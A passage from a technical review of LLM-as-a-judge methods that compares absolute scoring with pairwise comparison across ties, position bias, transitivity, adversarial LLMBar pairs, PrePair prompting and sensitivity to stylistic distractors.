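Equal scores can be correct when people also find two answers equal, but the table leaves out the pairs that people called ties. Kim and colleagues also ran MT Bench and Auto-J Eval with those pairs included, counting equal scores as a predicted tie. The 8x7B judge matched people on only 55% of pairs in MT Bench and 58% in Auto-J Eval, so its ties were not a good guide to which answers people found equal.

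Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) report ties separately in *PersEvalBench*. They tested prompted general models on 403 pairs of replies from a personal assistant. One reply in each pair correctly uses what the user said earlier, and the other contains one planted error, such as following an online-only requirement that the user has since dropped. Scoring rated the correct reply higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so the wrong reply scored higher in about 1%. Comparison picked the correct reply in 89.0%. Comparison leads by 26 points if ties count as errors and by 8 points if they get half credit. If ties are left out, scoring leads with 98% correct. Since every pair contains a real error, a tie means that the scores missed it.

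Landesberg ran a similar test with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, and pairwise comparison again showed differences that the scores did not. The comparison prompt allowed ties, but GPT-5 almost always picked a winner.

Picking a winner is only useful if the choice is stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Neither difference was statistically significant. A small average difference can hide large differences in both directions, but on many questions with almost equal scores, the models picked different winners when they repeated the comparison. Their choices should have been more consistent if they had found a real difference. Comparison therefore seems to recover real information on pairs like those in *PersEvalBench*, but to add noise when the answers are about equally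 good.

### Longer scales and a result in favour of scoring

A longer scale is an obvious remedy for ties. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three general models, which gave verdicts without feedback on 15,406 answers. Two answers drawn at random from the whole pool got the same score 50–58% of the time when the judges chose between "accept" and "reject", 24–30% of the time on a scale from 1 to 5, and 10–14% of the time on a scale from 0 to 100. Although the longest scale has 101 possible scores, the judges mostly gave multiples of five, and it separated answers only about as well as a scale with seven to ten equally used scores.

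Their study also contains a result in favour of scoring. For each prompt, they checked whether the judge's top answer was the one GPT-4 had rated highest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with GPT-4 on 60.7% of prompts when it scored answers from 0 to 100, and on 54.4% when it compared every pair of answers. The other two judges also agreed with GPT-4 more often when they used scores.

This is weak evidence against comparison in general, because the standard was itself a set of scores and the judges saw each pair in only one order. One judge, Nemotron, picked the first-listed answer on 67.5% of prompts with four answers, compared with the 25% expected without position bias. DeepSeek picked the last-listed answer on 44.6% of them. Gondara and colleagues recommend swapping or balancing the order, which would cancel much of this bias. Their result is still a warning for anyone who runs each comparison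 only once to save money.

### Averaging over the possible scores

Another remedy for ties is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, as Tripathi and colleagues do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measures how much this helps, with scores from 1 to 9 and half credit for ties. Averaging also works for comparison, because the judge assigns a probability to each possible choice. The judges compared each pair in both orders. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

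| Judge | Explanation first | Scoring, most likely score | Scoring, average | Comparison, most likely choice | Comparison, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0 | 88.0 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2 | 79.3 | 58.9 | 68.6 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Yes | 64.3 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
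| Prometheus 2 7B | No | 66.0 | 75.2 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

Averaging improved scoring accuracy in every row, and nearly all of the gain came from ties. Without an explanation, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs. Averaging gave the right answer on 69% of those pairs, compared with the 50% that comes from counting each tie as half correct. This difference accounts for 6.7 points of the 7.1-point rise from 72.2% to 79.3%.

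The method does much less for a judge that writes feedback first. Once the judge has written that an answer is good but slightly too long, it puts nearly all the probability on one score, and the average barely differs from it. GPT-4o's probabilities had a typical spread of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation, but only 0.3 points with one. For Prometheus 2 7B, averaging added 9.2 points without feedback and only 0.3 with it. A developer who wants the full benefit has to give up the feedback, which is often the reason for using such a judge. (Scoring the same answer several times and averaging the results is another way to break ties.)

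Writing feedback helped the smaller judges compare answers. Without it, Prometheus 2 7B fell below 50%. The paper suggests that comparing two answers takes a more capable model, and that small models need the written reasoning to do it. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, compared answers slightly better without writing an explanation.

The low comparison figures for Prometheus 2 show how it performs outside its training format, not how well it compares responses in general. This test used a nine-point scale and general prompts, and neither matched the judge's training. The same judge got 72.1% on RewardBench in Pombal and colleagues' tests. The low figures still matter to anyone who plans to write their own prompts.

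The paper also tests a mixed format in which the judge reads both answers and gives each a score. When the judges wrote explanations and their most likely scores were used, this format beat both pure formats for all three small judges. Prometheus 2 7B reached 71.0%, against 64.3% for scoring and 59.6% for comparison. Part of the advantage of comparison may therefore come from seeing the other answer, whether the judge then scores the answers or picks one.

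### Conflicts between a judge's scores and its choices

Two formats can reach similar accuracy and still disagree about individual pairs. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured this with prompted general models. They count a conflict in three cases:

- The judge scores one answer higher but prefers the other.
- The judge scores one answer higher but calls the comparison a tie.
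- The judge gives equal scores but picks a winner.

With scores from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B had conflicts on 23.3% of pairs, GPT-4o on 28.0% and Llama 3.2 3B on 36.7%. Only the first case is a real contradiction. In the third, the scale may have been too coarse.

To reduce conflicts in scoring, Wang and colleagues propose asking for a score from 1 to 100, taking the probability-weighted average and converting it back to the original scale. This reduced conflicts to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, 22.6% for GPT-4o and 29.2% for Llama 3.2 3B. Since the averages rarely tie, most of the remaining conflicts must be either real contradictions or pairs that the judge called a tie in the pairwise comparison.

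The two formats give more similar results when used to rank judges. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks judges by how well they tell good conversations from flawed ones, once by comparison and once by scores from 1 to 10, with half credit for ties. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. A judge chosen for its results in one format will therefore usually be decent in the other, though Auto-J is an exception.

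### Repeatable scores and transitive choices

Kim and colleagues also tested how consistent their judges were within each format. For scoring, they ran each judge three times with random sampling and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement. Alpha is 1 when all runs agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
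| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Training a model as a judge made its scores somewhat more repeatable. Using a larger base model generally helped more, and GPT-4's scores were much more repeatable than those of either Prometheus 2 judge.

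The 7B judge's choices among three answers were transitive in 97.60% of cases, and the 8x7B judge's in 96.75%. The rates for their base models, which had not been trained as judges, were 87.10% and 90.45%. GPT-4 reached 95.70%. The test data was of the same kind as the judges' training data, which probably helped the two trained judges.

The 97% transitivity and the alpha of 0.69 measure different things, so they don't show that the choices were more consistent than the scores. Alpha measures whether the judge gives the same answer the same score again, while transitivity measures whether its choices across different pairs avoid contradicting each other. A judge that scored at random would have an alpha of about 0, but one that chose at random would still pass the transitivity test about half the time. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive as long as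 no two answers had the same length.

Even two transitivity figures can be hard to compare. Wang and colleagues looked at groups of five answers and found a violation in 15.2% of groups for Llama 3.1 70B and 54.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. A group of five contains ten sets of three answers, so each group has ten chances to contain a violation. They also count it as a violation when the judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C, and most of the violations they found were of this kind.

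Many of these ties came from position bias. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the usual method records a tie when the two verdicts differ. Wang and colleagues instead add up the probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge gives A 50%, B 40% and a tie 10% when A comes first, but A 20%, B 70% and a tie 10% when B comes first. The usual method records a tie. The sums are 70 for A, 110 for B and 20 for a tie, so B wins. Adding the probabilities reduced violations in groups of five to 4.4% for the 70B model and 17.8% for the 3B model. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for the 70B model and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the 3B model. Ties counted as errors in that test, and this rule can lower accuracy in comparison as it does in scoring.

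### Assessing each answer alone before comparing

Judging an answer alone and comparing it with another may have different strengths, so a judge could do both. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this among 15 ways of prompting a judge, using 25 open general models and four sets of human-labelled pairs. Every method ended in a choice between two answers, so the study doesn't test scoring on its own.

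PrePair, the method with the best average accuracy, has the judge write an analysis of each answer separately and then compare the two with both analyses in view. It averaged 67.9%, against 66.2% for asking only which answer is better. The gain came mostly from a set of pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. On summaries written to specific requirements, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%. Asking for an ordinary explanation before the choice lowered average accuracy slightly, to 65.6%.

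PrePair also made the judge's choices depend less on the order of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha between the two orders was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the simple prompt and 0.42 when the judge explained first. Another method showed the judge its own contradictory verdicts and asked it to settle on one. Alpha rose to 0.87, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, to 66.8%.

PrePair was the best method for the ten weakest models, but the ten strongest did better when they first wrote their own criteria and a reference answer. The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the prompt did. With the simple prompt, accuracy ranged from about 50% for the weakest models to 84.5% for Llama 3.1 405B.

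Liu and colleagues also tested Prometheus 2 8x7B as a baseline. It averaged 65.2%, while its base model, Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 70.3%. Prometheus scored about three points higher than Mixtral on each of the two easier sets of pairs, but on the pairs with an attractive wrong answer it scored only 37.3%, against Mixtral's 58.9%.

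## Polished but wrong answers: both formats on LLMBar and MT-Bench

The pairs on which Prometheus 2 8x7B scored 37.3% come from LLMBar, a test set that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In 319 of its 419 pairs, the worse answer reads well but doesn't follow the instruction. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats on these 319 pairs and on ordinary answers from MT-Bench. Pairwise comparison mostly did better on the ordinary answers, but absolute scoring did better on the polished but wrong ones.

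### What the two test sets contain

Zeng and colleagues made the wrong answers in four ways:

- **Neighbor (134 pairs).** They took an instruction and looked for a similar one in the same dataset. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a well-written answer to the similar one became the wrong answer. If the instruction is to explain why the sky is blue, the wrong answer might be an elegant explanation of why sunsets are red.
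- **GPTInst (92 pairs).** GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, and ChatGPT answered it.
- **GPTOut (47 pairs).** GPT-4 answered the original instruction in a way that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect.
- **Manual (46 pairs).** The researchers built the pairs by hand.

They then kept only the difficult pairs. Four ChatGPT-based judges compared the two answers in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair, and the researchers dropped every pair for which most verdicts were correct. They checked the rest by hand. Two experts who hadn't helped build the set agreed on 57 of 60 sampled pairs, so the right answer rarely depends on personal preference.

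The other 100 LLMBar pairs are ordinary ones from existing datasets, which the researchers filtered and edited until one answer was objectively better.

Jeong and colleagues used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench of answers to the first question in each conversation. People could call two answers equal, and many of their choices reflect taste. Zeng and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 63% between people on MT-Bench.

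### Where each format won

The judges in this table are general models that gave a verdict without writing feedback. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparison | LLMBar ordinary, scoring | LLMBar ordinary, comparison | LLMBar adversarial, scoring | LLMBar adversarial, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.55 | 60.65 | 81 | 82 | 52.35 | 36.05 |
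| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 84 | 83 | 61.44 | 48.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.72 | 67.20 | 91 | 87 | 78.05 | 68.03 |
| GPT-4 | 54.64 | 67.90 | 93 | 95 | 82.76 | 77.74 |
| GPT-4o | 52.29 | 69.41 | 96 | 97 | 87.77 | 85.89 |

On the adversarial pairs, absolute scoring beat pairwise comparison for every judge, but the gap shrank as the judges got better. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 2 for GPT-4o, or six pairs out of 319.

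Guessing would get 50% on LLMBar in either format. Jeong and colleagues probably ran each comparison once. They don't describe swapping the order of the answers, and their percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pairs (36.05% is 115 out of 319), whereas averaging over two orders would often leave half a pair. Using one order seems to have made little difference. Liu and colleagues averaged over both orders on the same pairs and got 36.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68.3% for GPT-4o mini and 84.5% for GPT-4o.

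Ties hardly matter on LLMBar either, because Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. On MT-Bench they used whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and counted equal scores as a tie. The comparing judge could also declare a tie, so a random choice among its three options would be right a third of the time. A judge that scored at random would be right 20% to 40% of the time, depending on how many pairs people called ties.

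The large gap for GPT-4o on MT-Bench therefore depends partly on how often its scores tied. Jeong and colleagues also tested 358 chat pairs from RewardBench that have no ties, this time with averaged scores. GPT-4o got 93.85% by comparison and 90.22% by scoring, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 17. For the other three OpenAI models, comparison led by 4 to 12 points. These are different pairs, so the smaller gap isn't all due to the lack of ties, but comparison seems to have a real lead on ordinary chat answers.

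That lead disappears on the ordinary LLMBar pairs, where each format wins about as often as the other. Pairwise comparison may help most when both answers are acceptable and the judge must pick the one people prefer. When one answer obviously fails to follow the instruction, the format matters little.

Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the reversal. *The Comparative Trap* shows scoring ahead by 12.6 points on MT-Bench too in its chart, but leaves this model out of its table of MT-Bench results. The paper's LLMBar figures for Llama also contain a mistake. One table gives 61.44% as its accuracy by comparison, while two others give 61.44% for scoring and 48.59% for comparison. The first table repeats the scoring results for all four kinds of pair, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. Liu and colleagues measured 50.9% for this model by comparison, which supports the 48.59% figure.

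The size of the gap also depends on the prompt's wording. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap shrank from 16 points to less than 4 (46.08% by scoring and 42.32% by comparison). Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's average accuracy across the four kinds of adversarial pair from 73.1% to 80.8% just by adding rules to the comparison prompt, such as prioritizing faithful execution of the instruction. That gain is larger than GPT-4's gap between the formats. Jeong and colleagues already included such rules in both of their LLMBar prompts.

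### Prometheus 2 on the adversarial pairs

Jeong and colleagues ran the same test on Prometheus 2 7B, the only judge in their study trained in both formats. They don't say whether it wrote its usual feedback before the verdict.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | 43.28% | 32.84% |
| GPTInst | 92 | 54.35% | 33.70% |
| GPTOut | 47 | 55.32% | 57.45% |
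| Manual | 46 | 47.83% | 50.00% |
| All | 319 | 48.90% | 39.19% |

Scoring was almost ten points more accurate than comparing, but its 48.90% is no better than guessing. Comparing, at 39.19%, was worse than guessing. With 319 pairs, a judge that guessed would rarely land more than six points from 50%, so something about the wrong answers led the comparing judge to prefer them. In this test, scoring kept Prometheus 2 from favoring the wrong answers but did not enable it to tell which answer was right.

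The larger 8x7B version compared these pairs about as badly, and far worse than its base model did, so training as a judge seems to have made it more vulnerable. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the answers in the Preference Collection nearly always address the instruction and differ only in how well they do so. Training on them would then have done little to teach the judge to check whether an answer addresses the instruction at all.

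The whole gap for the 7B judge comes from Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, in which the wrong answer is a good answer to a different instruction. On GPTOut pairs, where the wrong answer attempts the right task, comparison beat scoring by one pair. The general models show a similar pattern. Including Prometheus 2, five of the six judges did at least as well by comparison as by scoring on GPTOut. There are only 47 such pairs, so this is suggestive at best, but it makes sense. A judge that sees a good answer beside a faulty one can use the first to find the fault in the second. If the two answers address different tasks, such as one about sunsets and one about the sky, the judge has to go back to the instruction, and a difference in style may distract it.

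### Correct explanations with wrong verdicts

To find out why judges failed at pairwise comparison, Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They read 100 explanations that led to a wrong verdict on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to choose.

Their main example is an instruction to write a witty headline that summarises an article about a study which found that eating spinach can increase intelligence. The human label marks "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" as the better headline. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" after writing that "Win" might seem exaggerated and that the tone might be too informal for some readers.

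This example is not very convincing. The judge's choice has a pun and states the finding, while the preferred headline turns it into a question. The two weaknesses the judge listed are minor, and neither is a failure to follow the instruction. In a clearer pair from the same paper, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the list as broader and more comprehensive and chose it, although the instruction had asked for one example.

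The count of 64 shows that accurate criticism can come with the wrong verdict, which matters to anyone who reads a judge's feedback. It is weaker evidence that comparison causes the problem. The prompt required the judge to list weaknesses for both answers, so some true criticism of the worse one was likely. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they didn't do the same review for scoring, where a judge might also name a serious flaw and then give the answer a 4.

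When the six general models in the next table were given an ordinary request to explain before choosing, accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell for four of them and rose by less than two points for the other two. Zeng and colleagues had found the same with GPT-4, whose average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. They noticed that the reasoning often favoured the better-looking answer.

### Writing about each answer before comparing

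Jeong and colleagues designed PrePair in response. The judge assesses each answer in a separate call, where it sees only the instruction and that answer, and names any critical drawbacks. It then gets the instruction, both answers and both assessments, and chooses between the answers. On the artificial intelligence pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in its separate assessment that the list went beyond the single example requested, and then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

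To test whether any structured explanation might have had the same effect, Jeong and colleagues ran a control in which the judge also wrote a separate assessment of each answer but could see both answers. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Comparison only | Explanation first | Assessments with both answers in view | PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.05% | 31.66% | 37.62% | 54.23% |
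| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75% | 41.07% | 43.26% | 53.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.59% | 50.47% | 61.44% | 70.84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.03% | 63.01% | 68.65% | 78.06% |
| GPT-4 | 77.74% | 77.12% | 78.37% | 80.88% |
| GPT-4o | 85.89% | 83.07% | 86.21% | 86.21% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, PrePair gained 18 points and the control gained less than two, which is the study's best evidence that the second answer distorts the judge's assessment of the first. For GPT-4o, the control matched PrePair, and both beat plain comparison by one pair.

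Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48%. That is the average of the relative gains, so a rise from 36% to 54% counts as 50%. The average gain is about 11 percentage points.

PrePair did better than scoring with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama, equally well with GPT-4o mini, and slightly worse with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It raised Prometheus 2 7B from 39.19% to 48.59%, which matched its result with scoring but was still no better than guessing. On the Neighbor pairs, Prometheus 2 rose only from 32.84% to 35.82%. Adding criteria that the judge wrote for each instruction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo a little further, to 58.31%.

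On the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, PrePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about three points each compared with plain comparison, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about as accurate with either method. In Liu and colleagues' larger test, PrePair's gains were mostly on the adversarial pairs, and there was no significant difference between the methods on MT-Bench.

It also needs three calls to the judge for each pair, while plain comparison needs one. A developer who ranks many answers can avoid most of the extra calls by storing the assessments. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would take 135 calls if the judge reassessed both answers for every pair, but 55 if it assessed each answer once and then compared the pairs.

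### Is comparison itself to blame?

Jeong and colleagues explain their results by analogy with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two candidates for an engineering job may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. The paper cites psychological research from the 1970s, which found that people simplify complex decisions by using only part of the information. A judge model has more to process when it compares two answers than when it scores one, so it may rely on whatever is easiest to notice.

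This fits the finding that weaker judges had larger gaps. It fits less well with the failure of explanations to help, since writing the points down should make a complex decision easier. The cited research is also mainly about complexity and distraction, while other research on people more directly compares judging one option with judging two. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand dictionaries. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for a small one in perfect condition than for one with twice as many entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. The superficial feature therefore mattered more when people judged each option alone. The analogy with people could support either prediction, and the PrePair control is much better evidence.

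A more serious problem is that Zeng and colleagues selected pairs on which ChatGPT had failed while comparing. Suppose scoring and comparison each get 70% of a large set of pairs right and make their errors independently. If we keep only the pairs that comparison got wrong, comparison gets 0% of them right and scoring still gets 70%, although neither format is better. The real filter was milder, because the judges in the later test were different models or versions. But the largest gap is for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is from the same family as ChatGPT. The filter may also have favoured PrePair over the control, since the control's assessments came from a judge that could see both answers.

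The filter can't fully explain why the adversarial pairs are hard, because models that score one answer at a time also do badly on them. Zeng and colleagues tested two such reward models, which don't write feedback, and they averaged only 31% and 38% accuracy. So a model that judges an answer alone can still be misled by polish. To measure how much each format adds to the problem, researchers need pairs that weren't selected using a comparing judge, such as pairs they make by changing only an answer's tone.

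Newer evidence suggests that a scoring judge does better with specific things to check. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) splits each of 842 instructions into a list of constraints. The judge decides whether an answer meets each constraint, and the answer's score is the share it meets. This worked better than asking which of two answers was better overall. All the answers to one instruction came from the same model, so they probably differed little in polish, and the advantage may come more from the checklist than from judging each answer separately.

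Even with a checklist, judges missed many violations. Wen and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the real violations and raises few false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge they tested, scored 0.681 on violations, compared with 0.744 for people. Its rankings of the answers had a correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for people's rankings. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.297 and a correlation of only 0.089, so its checklist scores were almost useless for telling which answer had followed the instruction better.

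## Changing only the style: how often each format changes its verdict

Zeng and colleagues selected LLMBar pairs on which judges making pairwise comparisons had failed, which favoured absolute scoring. Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own pairs. They had a language model rewrite an answer in a different style and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. In their main test, the new style reversed about 35% of verdicts from pairwise comparison and about 9% of verdicts derived from absolute scores.

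They use the term distractor feature for a property that has nothing to do with the criterion the judge should apply. Let $x$ be the prompt, $p$ the criterion and $y$ the answer. A rewrite $y_f$ adds the distractor feature $f$ but meets the criterion exactly as well as $y$ does. A judge with verdict $R$ is distracted if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p)$$

Whether a feature is a distractor depends on the criterion. A confident tone has no bearing on whether a sum is right, but it can affect how persuasive a speech is.

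The study covers three distractor features: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (wordy, needlessly complex language) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). One MT-Bench question asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The right answer is 38, but the original response gives 15, and the three rewrites, one for each feature, keep that wrong answer. The assertive rewrite calls 15 "indisputable", the prolix one reaches it "upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated", and the sycophantic one thanks the user for an interesting problem.

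### How the pairs were made

The first dataset has 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt combines a question with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules and then rewrote it with each distractor feature. It also wrote answers that broke one, two or three rules. The judge had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules.

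The second dataset comes from MT-Bench, where no program can check the answers. The judge first assessed a pair of existing answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote only the losing answer, with instructions to keep every fact, number and mistake, and the judge assessed the pair again. A flip means the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All were general models given a judging prompt, and none was trained to write feedback. Tripathi and colleagues took the verdicts from the probabilities of the possible outputs, and in pairwise comparisons they combined the results from both orders of presentation. The judges presumably wrote no explanations before their verdicts, since the study lists such explanations as future work.

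### Ties between equally good answers

In the first test, both answers follow all three rules, so the right verdict is a tie.

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 84.6% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Comparison | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |

Tripathi and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies small differences. A judge that has to pick the better answer looks for a difference between the two, and if both follow the rules equally well, style may be the only difference. The prompt allowed ties, but the judges rarely chose one.

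*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a newer study, supports this explanation. It tested the effect of adding source labels and similar decoration to one answer in each pair, and found that decoration mattered most when the answers differed little in content. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time when the content was otherwise identical, and 50.5% of the time when the decorated answer was slightly less specific. When the decorated answer left out a necessary step of the reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer almost every time.

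But the same bias could also affect the scores and be hidden by rounding. Suppose a judge would rate the plain answer 6.1 on the seven-point scale and the assertive one 6.3 if it could give fractional scores. The assertive answer wins the comparison, but both answers get a 6. The two formats would then differ in resolution, but the judge would be equally biased in both.

The study describes its scores as averages weighted by probability, and two different texts would almost never have exactly the same average. For 85% to 93% of pairs to tie, Tripathi and colleagues must have rounded the averages or used the most likely score. A fairer test would keep the decimals and apply the same tolerance to both formats. The method Wang and colleagues propose already allows this, since under it a pair ties whenever the difference in scores or probabilities is below a chosen threshold.

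Some of the pairs may also have been unequal. One of the published prompts, about the weather in the Arctic, forbids the words "yes" and "no". The plain answer follows this rule, but the assertive rewrite uses "no" twice, once in "no place for the faint of heart". The plain answer is therefore better, and a judge that scores the two equally has missed a violation. In another example, an advertisement for a camera, the assertive rewrite of a bad answer drops a required keyword that the bad answer contained. Two errors in a handful of examples don't show how common the problem is, but they weaken the claim that every tie was correct.

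Judges aren't always reluctant to declare a tie, either. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), general models compared two passages by their relevance to a search query. They declared a tie in roughly 24% to 45% of cases, even though one passage was more relevant. When they picked a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time.

### Rewriting the losing answer

The table shows the percentage of MT-Bench verdicts that flipped after o3-mini rewrote the losing answer.

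| Judge | Assertive, scoring | Assertive, comparison | Prolix, scoring | Prolix, comparison | Sycophantic, scoring | Sycophantic, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 42.5 | 12.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 36.0 |

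Pairwise comparison changed its verdict at least three times as often as absolute scoring in every case, and the three distractor features had almost the same average effect. On LLMBar, the gap between the formats shrank as the judges got better, but here Llama 3.3 70B has the largest gap of the four judges, at 29 points.

A flip could be a mistake or a correction of a wrong first verdict. This test can't distinguish the two because it didn't measure which answer was better. The design also counts only flips towards the rewritten answer. A judge biased against flattery would keep rejecting the losing answer after a sycophantic rewrite, so it would look perfectly stable.

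The experiment has no control in which o3-mini rewrote the losing answer in a neutral style, so we can't tell how much of the 35% comes from style and how much from rewording. Some pairs are so close that almost any change could flip the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, an average of 13.6% of repeated verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict, although only the order of the answers varied. Reading verdicts from probabilities removes the random variation between runs, but even a harmless paraphrase may shift those probabilities enough to flip a close pair. o3-mini is also a much stronger writer than some of the models that produced the original answers, such as Alpaca-13B, so its rewrites may have been better in ways that matter for an open-ended question.

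Rounding could make scoring look more stable here as well. Suppose the winner has a 5 and the loser a 4. If a confident tone raises the loser's score by one point, the two answers tie, which doesn't count as a flip, so the loser would have to gain two points to change the verdict. Pairs that start with equal scores are also a problem, because they have no losing answer to rewrite. If half the pairs had tied and still counted as unflipped, a flip rate of 9% among all pairs would be 18% among the pairs that could flip. Neither problem would matter much if the verdicts came from unrounded averages, but Tripathi and colleagues don't say whether they did in the flip test.

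These objections could narrow the gap considerably, but they probably wouldn't remove it, since even 18% would be about half the rate for pairwise comparison.

### When the assertive answer is worse

The strongest evidence for scoring comes from pairs in which one answer follows all the rules and the other breaks some. A program determined which answer was better, so this test does measure accuracy. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and the only distractor was assertiveness.

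Without the distractor, both formats generally identified the better answer, and did so more reliably when the worse one broke more rules. When GPT-4 made the worse answer assertive, comparison's accuracy fell sharply if that answer broke one or two rules, and fell less if it broke all three. Scoring's accuracy barely changed, however many rules the answer broke. A judge that gave every answer a 6 couldn't have produced this result, because it would have tied every pair and got none of them right. On this narrow task, then, scoring was sensitive to real violations and little affected by the assertive tone.

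The task probably suits absolute scoring unusually well because it has three explicit rules. A judge can check an answer against them without seeing another answer, much as the checklist judges on *IF-RewardBench* did. It is harder to write such rules for judging which of two travel posts is more engaging.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use style to raise a model's rank on a leaderboard. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench by Elo rating, once from comparisons and once from scores converted into choices. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked all six again. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons, while the changes in the ranking based on scores were smaller.

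But the lowest-ranked models under absolute scoring were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six in the original MT-Bench study, and a ranking that puts it near the bottom isn't much use, however stable it is. The two formats also started from different rankings, so the rewrites were applied to different models and the changes aren't directly comparable.

For leaderboards, comparison has an advantage that the Elo test doesn't measure. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four judges assessed 12 systems. When they scored answers from 0 to 5, their disagreement about the systems was about as large as the differences between the systems. When they compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the disagreement, measured as variance, was about a hundred times smaller than those differences. This agreement doesn't make comparison resistant to style, because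 judges that share a bias toward confident answers will also agree with each other. Comparison also requires showing each pair in both orders, because with only one order, position bias was 1.23 times the size of the median effect under study.

### Is a scoring judge stable or just insensitive?

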